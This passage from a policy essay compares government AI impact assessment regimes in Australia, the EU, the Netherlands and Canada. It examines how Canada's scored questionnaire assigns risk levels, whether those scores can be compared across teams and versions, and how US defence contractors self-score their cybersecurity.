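Central documents also change for political reasons. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. Because the framework is voluntary, a company that worries about misinformation can go on assessing it. If a government deleted the same subject from a mandatory form, most organisations would probably stop thinking about it. Locally designed assessments protect against such deletions, but only in organisations that want to keep assessing the subject.

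Voluntary frameworks can also acquire legal force. Under Texas's AI law, in effect since January 2026, a company can have a defence if it discovers its own violation through internal review while substantially complying with NIST's generative AI profile or a similar recognised framework. The profile has no pass mark, so companies will be the first to interpret substantial compliance, in documents they write themselves. Courts may come to accept those interpretations, as they did with employers' diversity offices. New Zealand's algorithm charter and the safety frameworks that AI developers publish also leave most of the judgement to the organisation that signs or writes them.

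## The case for a common core with local additions

A ministry could require every agency to answer the same short set of questions, using the same definitions, and then to assess the rest of the risk by whatever method it chose. This would give supporters of a uniform mandate answers they can compare, and each agency would still write down what only it knows, as supporters of local design want.

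A question belongs in the common core if the ministry will add up the answers, or will treat two systems differently because of them. Asking how often appeals overturn a system's decisions, for example, makes sense for both the claims model and the border cameras. A question about claimants whose illness varies from week to week doesn't apply at the border, so the benefits agency would ask it in its own part of the assessment.

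The core and the local part also partly protect against mistakes in each other. The caseworker's warning is still on file if the ministry's points table is badly weighted, and the agency still has to report its appeals if it puts little effort into the local part. It is hard to decide where the core should end, and Australia, the EU and the Netherlands have drawn the line in quite different places.

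### Australia's equivalence clause

Australia's policy took effect on 15 December 2025. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment*, an agency with a use that meets the common criteria can either fill in the government's tool or follow an internal process that integrates all the tool's provisions. The internal process must be consistent and deliver "the same (or a higher) risk outcome", and the agency must be able to revise it when the government updates the tool.

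"All provisions" covers a lot. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025) describes 12 sections, which run from the purpose of the system to fairness, privacy and people's ability to contest decisions. In the third section, staff judge the likelihood and consequence of each type of risk, look up the rating in a matrix and explain it in writing. So the clause mostly gives agencies freedom over procedure. A large agency can't drop a question, but it can put the questions into the risk software and approval meetings it already has, which should reduce duplicate work.

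The internal process has to match the tool on two ratings, inherent risk (the risk before the agency adds new controls) and residual risk (the risk that remains afterwards). Rating them separately fixes the weakness of the pilot's single rating. But when staff rate inherent risk, they may still assume that existing standard controls are in place. If caseworkers at the benefits agency have always reviewed rejections, the agency can treat their review as standard and rate the model's inherent risk as low, even though nobody yet knows how carefully they will review a rejection that a model recommends.

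The rules do not name anyone to check that an internal process qualifies. Agencies must report high-risk uses to the Digital Transformation Agency once they decide to deploy them. But each agency's own process determines which uses are high-risk, so an agency whose process rates every use too low will have nothing to report.

The agency could easily check the content by listing the tool's questions in one column and the places where its own process covers them in another. Checking the outcome is much harder, because the agency would have to use both the official tool and its own process to find out what rating the tool would have given.

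Suppose one team at the benefits agency rates 20 uses with the internal process, and another team rates the same 20 with the official tool. The ratings depend on judgement, so the teams would sometimes disagree even if both used the official tool. Say they would disagree in one case in five, and the first team's rating would be the lower one in half of those cases. The first team would then give a lower rating in 10% of cases, and the chance of at least one lower rating in 20 cases would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If "same or higher" is read strictly, as applying to every case, the internal process would usually fail the equivalence test even if it were an exact copy of the official tool.

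A sensible test is whether the internal process gives a lower rating more than 10% of the time. But telling 10% from 20% with reasonable confidence would take roughly 70 to 80 AI uses rated by both teams, more than the whole Australian pilot produced. The Digital Transformation Agency could more easily write a dozen fictional cases with agreed ratings and have every agency run them through its process. This would catch a process that rates a fraud detection model as harmless, but probably not one that is slightly too lenient.

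Even if every agency complies, the clause does little to make ratings comparable. A process that rated every use as high-risk would satisfy the clause, because it would never rate a use lower than the official tool does. The clause therefore protects the minimum level of care, but a cautious agency with its own process will look riskier than a relaxed one that uses the official tool. A ministry that wants to decide where to look should collect the core answers from every agency, including those with their own process.

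### Six headings and a form in the EU

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment before some organisations deploy a high-risk system. It applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The text now in force, which appears in RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, has six required headings. The benefits agency would have to describe:

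- the process in which it will use the claims model;
- how long and how often it will use it;
- which groups of people the model is likely to affect;
- the specific harms those people risk;
- how humans will oversee the model;
- what the agency will do if the harm happens, including how people can complain.

The law contains no scale for rating these harms and no cut-off score. Once the agency finishes the assessment, it must report the results to the national authority that enforces the Act and include the completed template.

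The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) delayed the duty from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were running late. The EU published the amending regulation on 24 July 2026, as the law firm Cuatrecasas reported in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Under the original wording of *Article 27*, the rights assessment had to "complement" a data protection assessment that already met some of the same obligations. The amended wording lets the agency refer to the relevant sections of that earlier assessment or copy them in.

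The template is still a draft. The Commission's AI Office published it on 16 November 2026, with input from the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), and is taking comments until 15 January 2027. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, deployers will have to use the final version. Article 27 describes the template as a way to simplify compliance, but an agency can't complete its notification without it. So the EU has no equivalent of Australia's clause. An agency with an excellent process of its own will still have to transfer the results to the form, but nobody will have to judge whether the two processes are equivalent.

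Companies that sell high-risk systems must also have a plan for monitoring them after sale, and the Commission was going to impose a template for it. Lawmakers removed that power in the same amending regulation so that companies could tailor their monitoring, and asked for a voluntary template by September 2027 instead. They said that common conditions should exist only where strictly necessary. They didn't explain why common conditions are strictly necessary for the rights assessment, but one plausible reason is that an outside authority receives every rights assessment, whereas a monitoring plan mainly guides the people who run the monitoring.

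### What a template can and cannot do

The legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero supports a template and has outlined the building blocks of one. In *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024), he argues that the assessment needs some measurement, so that designers can choose less harmful options and authorities can hold them to account. But guidelines and templates can only help with the judgement, which "cannot be fully automatised" because it depends on the context and on expert knowledge of rights law. For example, a six-week delay in a benefit payment may be a nuisance or a disaster, depending on what the claimant has to live on in the meantime. A form can include a question about this, but somebody has to know the answer and know how courts have treated similar cases.

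Mantelero also finds no single correct way to organise the experts, since the right arrangement depends on the product and the organisation. This supports leaving the procedure open. But a common core could usefully include Mantelero's recommendation to record how much confidence the assessment deserves, including the quality of the evidence and how far the experts agreed. A ministry could then distinguish an agency that measured its error rate from one that guessed it.

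This work makes the 2026 amendment look worse. Mantelero found that data protection assessments in practice paid minimal attention to other rights. The benefits agency's assessment may describe its claims records in detail but include only two sentences on what happens to people who lose their income. The agency is allowed to reuse only the parts that already meet the new duty, but it decides which parts those are. Reuse will save time on describing the data, but it will probably also bring some thin analysis of rights into the new form.

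A later method avoids putting unlike harms on one scale. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) provides one questionnaire for researchers who apply for EU funding and another for the people who review their projects. It is expert advice, not official EU guidance. Researchers rate likelihood and severity on four levels for each right, with no numeric scores and no averaging across rights, according to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026). Low ratings on other rights therefore can't offset a severe threat to one. A ministry could still use such ratings to list every system with a top rating on any right, but it couldn't rank the systems on the list.

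### Can a country ask for more?

If Article 27 sets only a minimum, each member state can add local requirements. The legal argument for this is that the AI Act's main purpose is to set common rules for selling AI systems across the EU. A country can't add its own rules for sellers, but a city isn't regulating the product when it decides whether to use a system or how carefully to assess it first.

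Supporters draw an analogy with trade law. In *Keck* (1993), the EU's Court of Justice allowed France to ban shops from reselling goods at a loss, because the ban concerned how shops sold things and affected all traders equally. By the same reasoning, a company that sells claims models couldn't use EU law to challenge a country that requires its agencies to do a longer assessment, or an agency that decides not to use AI at all.

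The main difficulty is that the preamble to the AI Act rules out national restrictions on the use, development or marketing of AI systems unless the Act authorises them. Supporters can reply that a government instructing its own agencies isn't restricting anybody else's use. This reply seems convincing for the benefits agency but is weaker for banks and insurers, because a country that demanded more from them would be regulating private users in its market.

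The answer matters because the six headings leave gaps. Apart from human oversight, the only measures they require are for when harm happens, and none requires the agency to test the model on small groups first. A country that wanted such tests would need the power to go beyond Article 27.

### A fixed conversation in the Netherlands

The Dutch government's Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment, usually called IAMA from its Dutch name, prescribes a discussion but not its result. Researchers at Utrecht University wrote it for the interior ministry in 2021, when the country was already dealing with a scandal in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud.

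A team of people with different jobs, such as a manager, a lawyer, a data scientist and someone who will work with the system, answers the questions together and records its reasons, without calculating a total score. The team discusses why the organisation wants the algorithm, then the data and the technology, and then how staff will use the output. Finally, for each right that the algorithm affects, the team considers how serious the infringement is, whether the algorithm will achieve its aim, whether a less harmful method would do, and whether the aim justifies the harm.

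This format is much more likely to bring out local knowledge than a form that one person fills in. A caseworker in the room can mention that some claimants apply only on their good days, and the data scientist can immediately work out how that affects the training data. But much depends on who attends. Claimants will be there only if the agency invites them, and a caseworker may hesitate to contradict the manager who wants the system.

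In 2022 the Dutch parliament passed a motion asking the government to make a human rights assessment compulsory before public bodies use algorithms to evaluate people or make decisions about them. The Utrecht researchers guided 15 government organisations through IAMA and published the lessons in 2024. Those lessons are useful for learning how to run the discussions, but they are weak evidence that the discussions prevent harm, because the method's designers were guiding the participants and an unsupervised team in a hurry may do much worse.

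Discussion also takes a lot of staff time. If eight people meet for three half-days, one assessment takes about 100 hours, and 200 systems would take about 20,000 hours, or roughly 12 full-time staff for a year. A ministry could instead use a short common form to find the 40 riskiest systems and require a discussion only for those, which would take a fifth of the discussion time.

### Growing cores and empty local parts

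The people who add questions to a common form don't have to answer them. They add a question after every scandal, and an official who deletes one risks being blamed if the next scandal involves it. So a core of 15 questions may well grow to 60 in ten years, which would leave agencies no time for their own questions.

The Catalan *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, which combines the data protection and rights assessments in one document, is 64 pages long. Its first 19 pages cover the project description and which assessments are necessary. Separate forms can also add paperwork. Catalonia's data protection authority has released a free tool that rates four risk indicators for each affected right (Rijo, 2026, *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*). Once the EU template is final, a Catalan agency that wants to use this tool will have to fill in both.

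A ministry could limit the core to 20 questions, so that anyone proposing a new one has to name one to remove. Lawmakers can also shrink a core, as the EU's decision on monitoring plans shows. But that decision was part of a package to make compliance easier, and the same pressure for easier compliance could remove questions that protect people.

The local part has the opposite problem, because busy agencies skip what is optional. The Australian tool does not require outside expertise. In the EU, according to the European Commission's *Recital 96*, organisations "could involve" representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations, so an agency can skip talking to claimants without breaking a rule. Lack of knowledge may matter as much as lack of time. FRA (2025) interviewed providers, deployers and experts, and found that many people who develop, sell or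 use high-risk AI do not know how to assess its risks to rights systematically, so a blank box won't help them much.

One remedy is to require the local part but let each agency decide its content. The ministry could ask every agency to name a risk that the form doesn't cover and say who pointed it out. Some answers would be boilerplate, and an agency could still answer "none", but a claimants' group could dispute that if the ministry published the answers. ENNHRI (2025), the European network of national human rights institutions, asked for guidance on conducting the EU assessments and for meaningful public consultation on the template. The Commission has invited public comments on the draft, but it is recruiting only deployers to test it, so people like the claimants may not see how it works in practice until later.

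An agency can also avoid both the core and the local additions by deciding that its system falls outside the rules. FRA warns that unclear guidance on which systems count as high-risk could create loopholes. In Australia, each agency decides whether a use meets the criteria. A ministry that relies on a common core should therefore check a sample of the systems agencies have screened out.

### Who decides what is equivalent

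Critics of equivalence clauses can argue that they shift the dispute over uniform tools to the meaning of "equivalent", which is vague. The agency wants its own process to count as equivalent, and it is usually the only party that has studied both that process and the prescribed tool.

The EU has a rule of this kind for products that contain AI and already fall under older safety laws. Under the 2026 amendments, the Commission can limit particular requirements of the AI Act where those laws give an equivalent level of protection. It must specify the products, the requirements and any conditions in a public legal act. It decides once for a whole class of products, so individual manufacturers don't have to argue for equivalence.

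Australia could do something similar by having the Digital Transformation Agency approve internal processes and publish a list of those it approves. The approvals would need to lapse whenever the tool changed substantially, because a process that matched the old version might lack a question added in the new one. This would burden agencies with their own processes and the officials who check those processes, but any agency that found it too heavy could use the government's tool.

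## Canada's scored questionnaire and whether its scores can be compared

Canada's federal government has gone further towards a uniform mandate than Australia or the EU. Every department that wants software to make or support decisions about people's rights or benefits must fill in the same online questionnaire, and the score determines which safeguards are required. The rules don't let departments substitute an equivalent assessment, so a department that can't comply has to ask a government review board for an exception. Canada also publishes the completed questionnaires, so it is the best place to look for evidence on whether scores can be compared.

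### How the scoring works

The questionnaire comes from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which writes administrative rules for the rest of the federal government. In October 2025, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the official description, listed 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, meaning the steps a department has taken to limit harm. The points available for risk were:

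| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project (reasons for automating, who the clients are) | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Type of decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact on people and the environment | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

The calculation works like this:

1. Add up the points for the risk answers. This is the raw impact score, with a maximum of 169.
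2. Add up the points for the mitigation answers, with a maximum of 75.
3. If the mitigation score is at least 80% of its maximum, which is 60 points, take 15% off the raw score. Otherwise leave the raw score alone.
4. Divide the result by 169. Up to 25% is level I (little to no impact), 26% to 50% is level II (moderate), 51% to 75% is level III (high), and anything above that is level IV (very high).

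Suppose the benefits agency's claims model has a raw score of 45, which is 26.6% of 169 and puts it in level II. If the agency has 60 mitigation points, the deduction lowers the score to 38.25, or 22.6%, and the model moves to level I. If it has 59 points, the model stays in level II. In an older version of the tool, a department earned one point for logging staff overrides of the system, so keeping that log could decide the level.

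The Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets out what each level requires. In the text that applied from April 2023, the main differences were these:

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review, with published findings | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Analysis of effects on different groups | None | Required | Required | Required |
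| Notice that a system is in use | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description | Notice and a published description |
| Explanation | General, published | Individual reasons for anyone refused a benefit | As level II | As level II |
| Final decision | System may decide alone | System may decide alone | A human must decide | A human must decide |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

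So one mitigation point could exempt the agency from an expert review, a group analysis and a public notice. Claimants would also lose the directive's guarantee of individual reasons for a refusal, although other laws might still entitle them to reasons. In its *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the Secretariat proposed requiring notice and some staff training at level I as well, but expert review would still have started at level II.

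Any cut-off treats similar scores differently, as the 1987 software method did with contractors at 79% and 80%. Canada's deduction lowers a project's level only for raw scores of 44 to 49, 87 to 99, and 129 to 149, which is about 40 of the 170 possible scores. A department with a raw score of 60 stays in level II whatever its mitigation score, and a department that raises its mitigation score from 20 to 55 gets no deduction. The deduction is a strong incentive for a few projects near a boundary and no incentive for the rest.

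The published bands also have small gaps between them. A raw score of 43 is 25.4%, which falls between level I's upper limit and level II's lower limit. The software presumably rounds, but a reader with only the official description can't tell which duties would apply.

### Unknown answers

Staff who don't know the answer to a question must choose the lowest-scoring option. This is a cautious rule for the mitigation questions, because a department that isn't sure whether it has a safeguard gets no points for it. For the risk questions, it has the opposite effect, because a department can get a lower risk score by knowing less about its system. For example, if two departments buy the same model, one might investigate, find that the model's workings are hard to explain, and get risk points for that. The other might never find out, answer "no", and get none.

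The Secretariat has fixed part of this. Under its *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), staff can answer "unsure" when asked whether the training data represent the clients or contain biases, but they must explain why. A better general rule would be for staff who are unsure to choose the highest-scoring option, which would give departments a reason to find out. This could push almost every project into a high level at the design stage, when much is still unknown. The rule could therefore apply only when departments complete the required second assessment before the system goes live, since they should know the answers by then.

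### One published assessment

Employment and Social Development Canada, the department responsible for unemployment insurance, has published its assessment of a model a little like the claims model. An officer may have to recalculate a benefit when new information arrives about a claim, such as a corrected record of earnings. According to the department's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, about 300,000 of these recalculations have come in every year since 2013, and the number passed 1.7 million during the pandemic.

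The department used past claims to train a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees. For each old claim in the backlog, the model predicts whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department can then close the "no change" cases and send the others to officers. Officers also check a random selection of the "no change" cases and recalculate any claim that a claimant asks about.

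The raw score was 30. The department used an earlier version of the questionnaire, and an older edition of the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* gives maximums of 126 points for risk and 46 for mitigation. If those totals applied, the raw score was 23.8% of the maximum, which is level I, and the mitigation score of 29 was 63%, too low for the deduction. The department therefore had no duty to commission an expert review or to tell claimants about the model.

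Of the 30 points, 18 came from questions about data, such as whether the system uses personal information, takes data from several sources or connects to other systems. Only five came from the questions about how seriously the decision could affect people's rights, dignity, health and finances, and the environment. The department chose "little to no impact" for all five questions, an answer that earns one point each time.

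The department also answered "no" when asked whether its clients were particularly vulnerable and whether the stakes were very high. Many of these clients have lost their jobs, so another team could reasonably have answered "yes" to the first question. Three more points would have made this a level II system. The project section had 27 points spread over about nine scored questions, so a single "yes" could well have been enough.

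The written answers don't help much. The department pasted the same paragraph into six of them, saying that the model will reduce the backlog so that officers can concentrate on the cases that matter most. That's a sensible answer to the questions about public benefits and reasons for automating. But the department also uses it to explain why the effects will be brief and why the effects on rights, equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy will be small. A shorter backlog has no bearing on any of these. The department uses another sentence, about reducing the inventory of claims, to explain the effects on both claimants' health and ecosystems.

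In its most informative answer, which is about money, the department reports that the model identifies claims with no change in benefits at a rate of 90%, and that the worst case is a claimant who should get more money but ends up in the "no change" group. The 90% could mean that nine out of ten claims in that group really have no change, so closing 100,000 of them would leave 10,000 people with the wrong benefit, some too low and some too high. Or it could mean that the model finds 90% of the claims with no change, in which case readers can't tell from the figure how many of the closed claims are wrong.

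The department also gave two contradictory answers. Among the risk questions, it answered that the system will interface with other IT systems, which added four points. Among the mitigation questions, it answered that the information stays within a closed system, defined in the question as one with no connection to the internet, the intranet or any other system. That answer added one point. Staff may have read "closed" loosely. Correcting either answer wouldn't have changed the level, but the contradiction suggests that nobody compared the two parts before publication.

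The model may still be fairly harmless because the claims are old, officers can reverse a mistake, and anyone who enquires gets a recalculation. But claimants have to know there is a reason to enquire, and level I required no notice.

### Nobody has to check the lowest scores

An expert reviewer would probably have caught these problems. Under the Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025), reviewers first check the answers against the available evidence and confirm the impact level. If they find discrepancies, they stop until the department has dealt with them.

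However, the guide applies only to systems in levels II to IV. A department that scores its own system at 24% avoids the review that might have found the right score was 30%. So the tool checks for overestimates and for mistakes within the higher levels, but not for the most important mistake, which is placing a risky system in level I. Such mistakes can be honest, but organisations sometimes misreport on purpose, as some US defence contractors have done with their security scores.

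Departments can ask the Secretariat's staff how to interpret questions, but they don't have to. *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (Kaye, 2024) reports an official's view that assessments are more robust when departments ask. The Secretariat could improve the process with little extra work by having experts review a few randomly chosen level I assessments each year. With one or two new level I systems a month, reviewing a quarter of them would mean three to six reviews a year.

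### Six years of revisions

The directive took effect in April 2019 and applies to systems that departments developed or bought after April 2020. The first version of the tool had around 57 questions, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Archived)*. The older edition with 126 risk points had 85 questions, and the 2025 version had 106. A ministry with a common core of questions has to worry about this kind of growth, though many of the new questions fill gaps.

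The Secretariat had started four reviews of the directive by 2024, according to its *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). The third led to the *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023), which extended the rules to decisions about government employees, such as hiring and security screening. The amendments also required departments to publish their assessments before launching a system, and added questions to the tool about the reasons for automating and the effects on people with disabilities. The fourth review produced the 2025 revision.

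These changes make it hard to compare scores over time. A raw score of 30 was 23.8% of the old maximum and is 17.8% of the new one. Converting to percentages doesn't solve the problem, because the questions changed too. Staff used to estimate what a decision's effects "will likely be", but under the 2025 wording they estimate what the effects "may be", which should lead a careful team to choose a higher option. The Secretariat also replaced the question about whether clients are particularly vulnerable with one about whether the service reaches "equity denied groups". An employment insurance team that answered "no" to the first might have to answer "yes" to the second.

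One aim of the fourth review was to align the questions with how departments interpret them, so officials evidently knew that departments had been reading some of them in ways the Secretariat had not intended. The Secretariat has also written a guide to make answers more consistent, according to its page on the *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*.

The people who fill in the form have also changed. Early assessments often came from IT departments, and Kaye reports that officials see better ones when lawyers and specialists in the service take part. The Canadian immigration department's assessments improved in this way. A 2020 score and a 2024 score may therefore differ because different kinds of people produced them.

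Canada's approach of revising its questionnaire seems better than freezing the form for ten years, which would keep scores comparable but prevent a ministry from adding questions about new technologies. Departments have to review their assessments regularly, so scores from the current version should gradually replace older ones. Until then, only scores from the same version can be compared fairly.

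### How many systems have a score

Kaye counted 22 assessments that departments had published by August 2024, nearly half of them about systems at the immigration department. The total has since grown. The immigration department released an assessment of facial recognition for passports in August 2025, according to the Open Government Portal, the government's public data site.

In November 2025 the Canadian government published its first register of AI systems, which it described in *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025) as a step towards public trust. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed every entry, counting 409 systems in 42 organisations, and found few completed impact assessments. They also cite a separate count in which only 4% of 303 automated government tools had a public assessment.

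Most of the registered systems may not need an assessment, so dividing 22 by 409 doesn't show that departments ignore the rules about 95% of the time. The Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive covers only systems that make or support an administrative decision, meaning one that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. It doesn't cover spam filters or chatbots that direct people to government websites. The directive also excludes research projects, most systems from before April 2020, and national security systems. Some organisations are exempt by law. For example, the Canada Revenue Agency has a model in the register that looks for fraudulent transactions in billions of records, but the directive doesn't apply to the agency.

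Das and colleagues found that 44% of the registered systems were still in development, and departments don't have to publish an assessment until just before launch. They also found that 86.3% of the systems were intended for government employees. Internal use is a weaker excuse for not publishing an assessment than it seems, because the directive also covers systems that officers use to decide which applications to look at first, such as the employment insurance model.

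The register isn't a complete list either. Chinook, a tool that the immigration department has used to process visa applications, doesn't appear in it under that name. According to the OECD, the register is an early version that officials assembled from existing sources, including published impact assessments. To calculate a compliance rate, someone would have to work out which of the listed systems are in use, recent enough for the rules to apply, in a covered organisation and involved in decisions about people. The register often lacks the details needed to do this. The low number of assessments is therefore a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't show how often departments break the rules.

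### Would two teams give the same score?

Equal scores can mean equal risk only if different assessors give the same system roughly the same score. Nobody seems to have tested this on Canada's tool by having separate teams assess the same systems, but researchers have tested it on a computer security scale.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates software flaws from 0 to 10. To get the basic score in the version that researchers tested, an analyst answers eight multiple-choice questions, such as whether an attacker needs a password and whether the attack works over a network. A formula converts the answers into a score. Scores of 9 or more are rated critical, 7 to 8.9 high, and so on. Like Canada's tool, CVSS is meant to let people compare scores that others produced.

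Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 CVSS users. They disagreed about some of the scale's questions even for very common types of flaw. In a follow-up survey, 59 participants rated the same flaws again, and 68% of them gave different severity ratings. This figure counts people rather than ratings, so the share of individual ratings that changed was probably much lower. Most participants knew about the scale's problems and still thought it was useful.

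Canada's questions seem harder to answer consistently. Whether an attacker needs a password is a fact about the software, but whether a decision has a "moderate" or "high" impact on someone's dignity depends on who is judging. However, Canada recommends using a team with several kinds of expertise, and teams may be more consistent than individuals. The tool also has many more questions, so mistakes on some can cancel out mistakes on others.

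If the mistakes are random, they largely cancel out. Suppose 20 of the 65 risk questions call for judgement, and a team's answer to each is equally likely to be two points too high or two points too low. The total will typically be off by 2 × √20, or about 9 points out of 169. If two such teams scored the same system, their totals would differ by about 10 points on average. The scale has three boundaries between levels, so if systems are spread evenly over the scale, the teams would put the system in different levels about 18% of the time (3 × 10 ÷ 169). This is a problem for systems near a boundary but tolerable for the others.

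But a team's mistakes probably go in the same direction. A team that wants to launch its system, or that has never met a claimant, will tend to underestimate the impact on every question. If all 20 answers are two points too low, the total is 40 points too low, which is nearly the width of a level. Adding questions doesn't reduce this kind of error. The employment insurance team chose the lowest option for all five types of impact, which could be accurate or could reflect this kind of error.

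If a ministry averages the scores of 200 systems, random errors will nearly disappear, but any shared tendency to score low will remain. The rule about choosing the lowest option for unknown answers creates such a tendency. The average might therefore be a decent way to compare two years in which departments used the same version of the questionnaire, but it would be a poor estimate of how risky the government's systems are.

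### Would the same score mean the same risk?

Even if every team answered accurately, two systems with the same score could carry very different risks. Data questions are worth 55 points and impact questions 52. A system that scored the maximum on data and nothing elsewhere would be at 32.5%, and one that scored the maximum on impact and nothing elsewhere would be at 30.8%, so both would be in level II. Real systems don't look like this, because one that seriously affects people usually uses data about them. But the weights mean that a less harmful system can score as high as a more harmful one if it connects to more databases.

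The weights also limit which systems can reach the top level. A system with no points for data and full marks in every other area would have 114 points, or 67.5%, which is level III. It would need at least 15 points for data to reach level IV, where ministers have to approve it. A system that makes irreversible decisions from a small, tidy set of records might therefore never reach level IV.

Scores are also hard to compare across services of different sizes because, in the 2025 wording, staff report what proportion of a service's clients the system will cover. Staff would give the same answer for a system that covers all 400 applicants for a rare permit and one that covers all four million recipients of a pension, although a 1% error rate would affect four people in the first case and 40,000 in the second.

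Tony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) examines a related method, the risk matrix, which is a table like the one in Australia's tool that turns a harm's likelihood and severity into a rating such as "medium". Cox showed that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of pairs of hazards, sometimes fewer than 10%. They can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, or a higher rating to the smaller of two risks. When severe harms tend to be rare and mild ones common, Cox found, a matrix can be "worse than useless", producing worse decisions than choosing at random.

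A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a matrix puts probability and severity on scales from 0 to 1, and calls each one "low" below 0.5 and "high" above it. A hazard that is low on both gets a low rating, and a hazard that is high on only one gets a medium rating. The size of the risk is probability times severity. Suppose also that the two numbers add up to 0.75 for every hazard, so more severe harms are rarer. A hazard with a probability of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 has a risk of 0.14 and a low rating. One with a probability of 0.7 and a severity of 0.05 has a risk of 0.035 and a medium rating. The matrix ranks the second hazard higher, though the first is four times as large a risk. In fact, every hazard in this set with a low rating is a bigger risk than every hazard with a medium rating.

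Canada's tool isn't a matrix, so this failure doesn't carry over directly, but Cox's complaint about identical ratings still applies. Raw scores of 44 and 84 both fall in level II and carry the same duties, though one is almost twice the other. Canada's method also adds points, whereas Cox multiplies likelihood by severity, so the severity of a harm adds the same number of points however likely the harm is. Cox's other main worry, that different users can rate the same risk in opposite ways because the categories are subjective, applies to both matrices and Canada's questionnaire.

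How much this matters depends on how the government uses the scores. Choosing which systems to examine more closely takes much less precision than ranking them, and even a mediocre questionnaire can help with it. But Canada uses the levels to assign duties, including the duty to be reviewed, so when a system's level is too low, people may not get a notice or an explanation they should have received.

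The 2024 proposals for the directive included a duty to record complaints, unexpected impacts and cases where staff overrode a system. If departments published those figures, anyone could check whether level II systems have more problems per thousand decisions than level I systems. Complaints would be hard to compare across levels, though, because only the higher levels have traditionally required notice.

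### What outsiders can do with published answers

Canada's record is useful even if its scores aren't comparable, because it contains the answers as well as the totals. Anyone can read the employment insurance assessment, notice the repeated paragraph and recalculate the score. If the department had kept the document private, as organisations can with data protection assessments in the EU, outsiders would have known at most that the system was rated level I.

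Outsiders can also run the tool. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, the tool's front page, explains that the software is open source and that the questionnaire takes at least 35 minutes to complete. Other governments, including New Zealand's, have taken an interest in it. Researchers could test Canada's tool as Wunder and colleagues tested CVSS, by giving the published project descriptions to three teams, asking each team to score all the systems, and comparing the results with each other and with the official scores. At half a day per system, scoring 22 systems would take the three teams 33 days of work in total. The teams would know less than the departments do, so some differences would come from missing information rather than from judgement, but a large disagreement on the questions about impact would still cast doubt on whether scores can be compared.

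Departments publish their answers in both ordinary documents and a machine-readable format. A journalist could therefore collect every department's answer to the same question and list, for example, the benefits or immigration systems whose owners answered that their clients weren't vulnerable. This comparison doesn't use the points, but it requires everyone to have answered the same question, so it couldn't be made from a collection of locally designed assessments.

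Lawyers already use the assessments. William Tao, an immigration lawyer Kaye spoke to, relies on them as his main public source of information about the systems that affect his clients' cases. Tao has criticised the assessment process, but he was surprised that the immigration department published a detailed group analysis with its assessment of a tool for sorting young people's work permit applications. Lawyers learned from it that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affected how the tool categorised applicants. Earlier requests for such analyses had mostly failed.

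The 2023 directive lets people challenge the decision in their own case, but it doesn't require a department to respond to someone who points out that an assessment contradicts itself. The American environmental model is stronger in this respect because agencies have to answer public comments. A claimant can still learn from the employment insurance assessment that officers will recalculate a claim if the person affected gets in touch.

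## Whether known scoring rules are gamed

Canada's questionnaire gives departments a reason to answer too favorably, since one mitigation point can move a system down a level. But nobody has to re-score level I systems, so readers can't tell from the published record how often this happens.

American defence contracting offers better evidence. Since 2020, companies that handle sensitive military information have scored their own cybersecurity with a public formula, and government assessors have re-scored some of them. The scores cover computer networks rather than AI, but the Pentagon has the same problem as the ministry with its 200 systems. It has too many companies to inspect, so it asks them to score themselves.

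### From a signature to a score

The US Defense Department buys from about 200,000 private companies, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Many store "controlled unclassified information", such as technical drawings, which isn't secret but which they may not make public. The department told those companies to follow NIST SP 800-171, a list of 110 security requirements. The deadline was the end of 2017, according to slides by DIBCAC (2020), the department's team of cybersecurity assessors.

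At first, contractors weren't scored. They promised to meet the requirements by signing contracts that contained them, and the department rarely checked further. In 2019 its inspector general found that contractors weren't implementing the requirements consistently.

The department published a scoring method that November. From late 2020, contractors had to file their scores in the Supplier Performance Risk System (SPRS), a government database that contracting officers consult before awarding work. There was no minimum score, so a company could file a score of −50 and still win the contract, as long as it gave a date by which it expected to reach 110.

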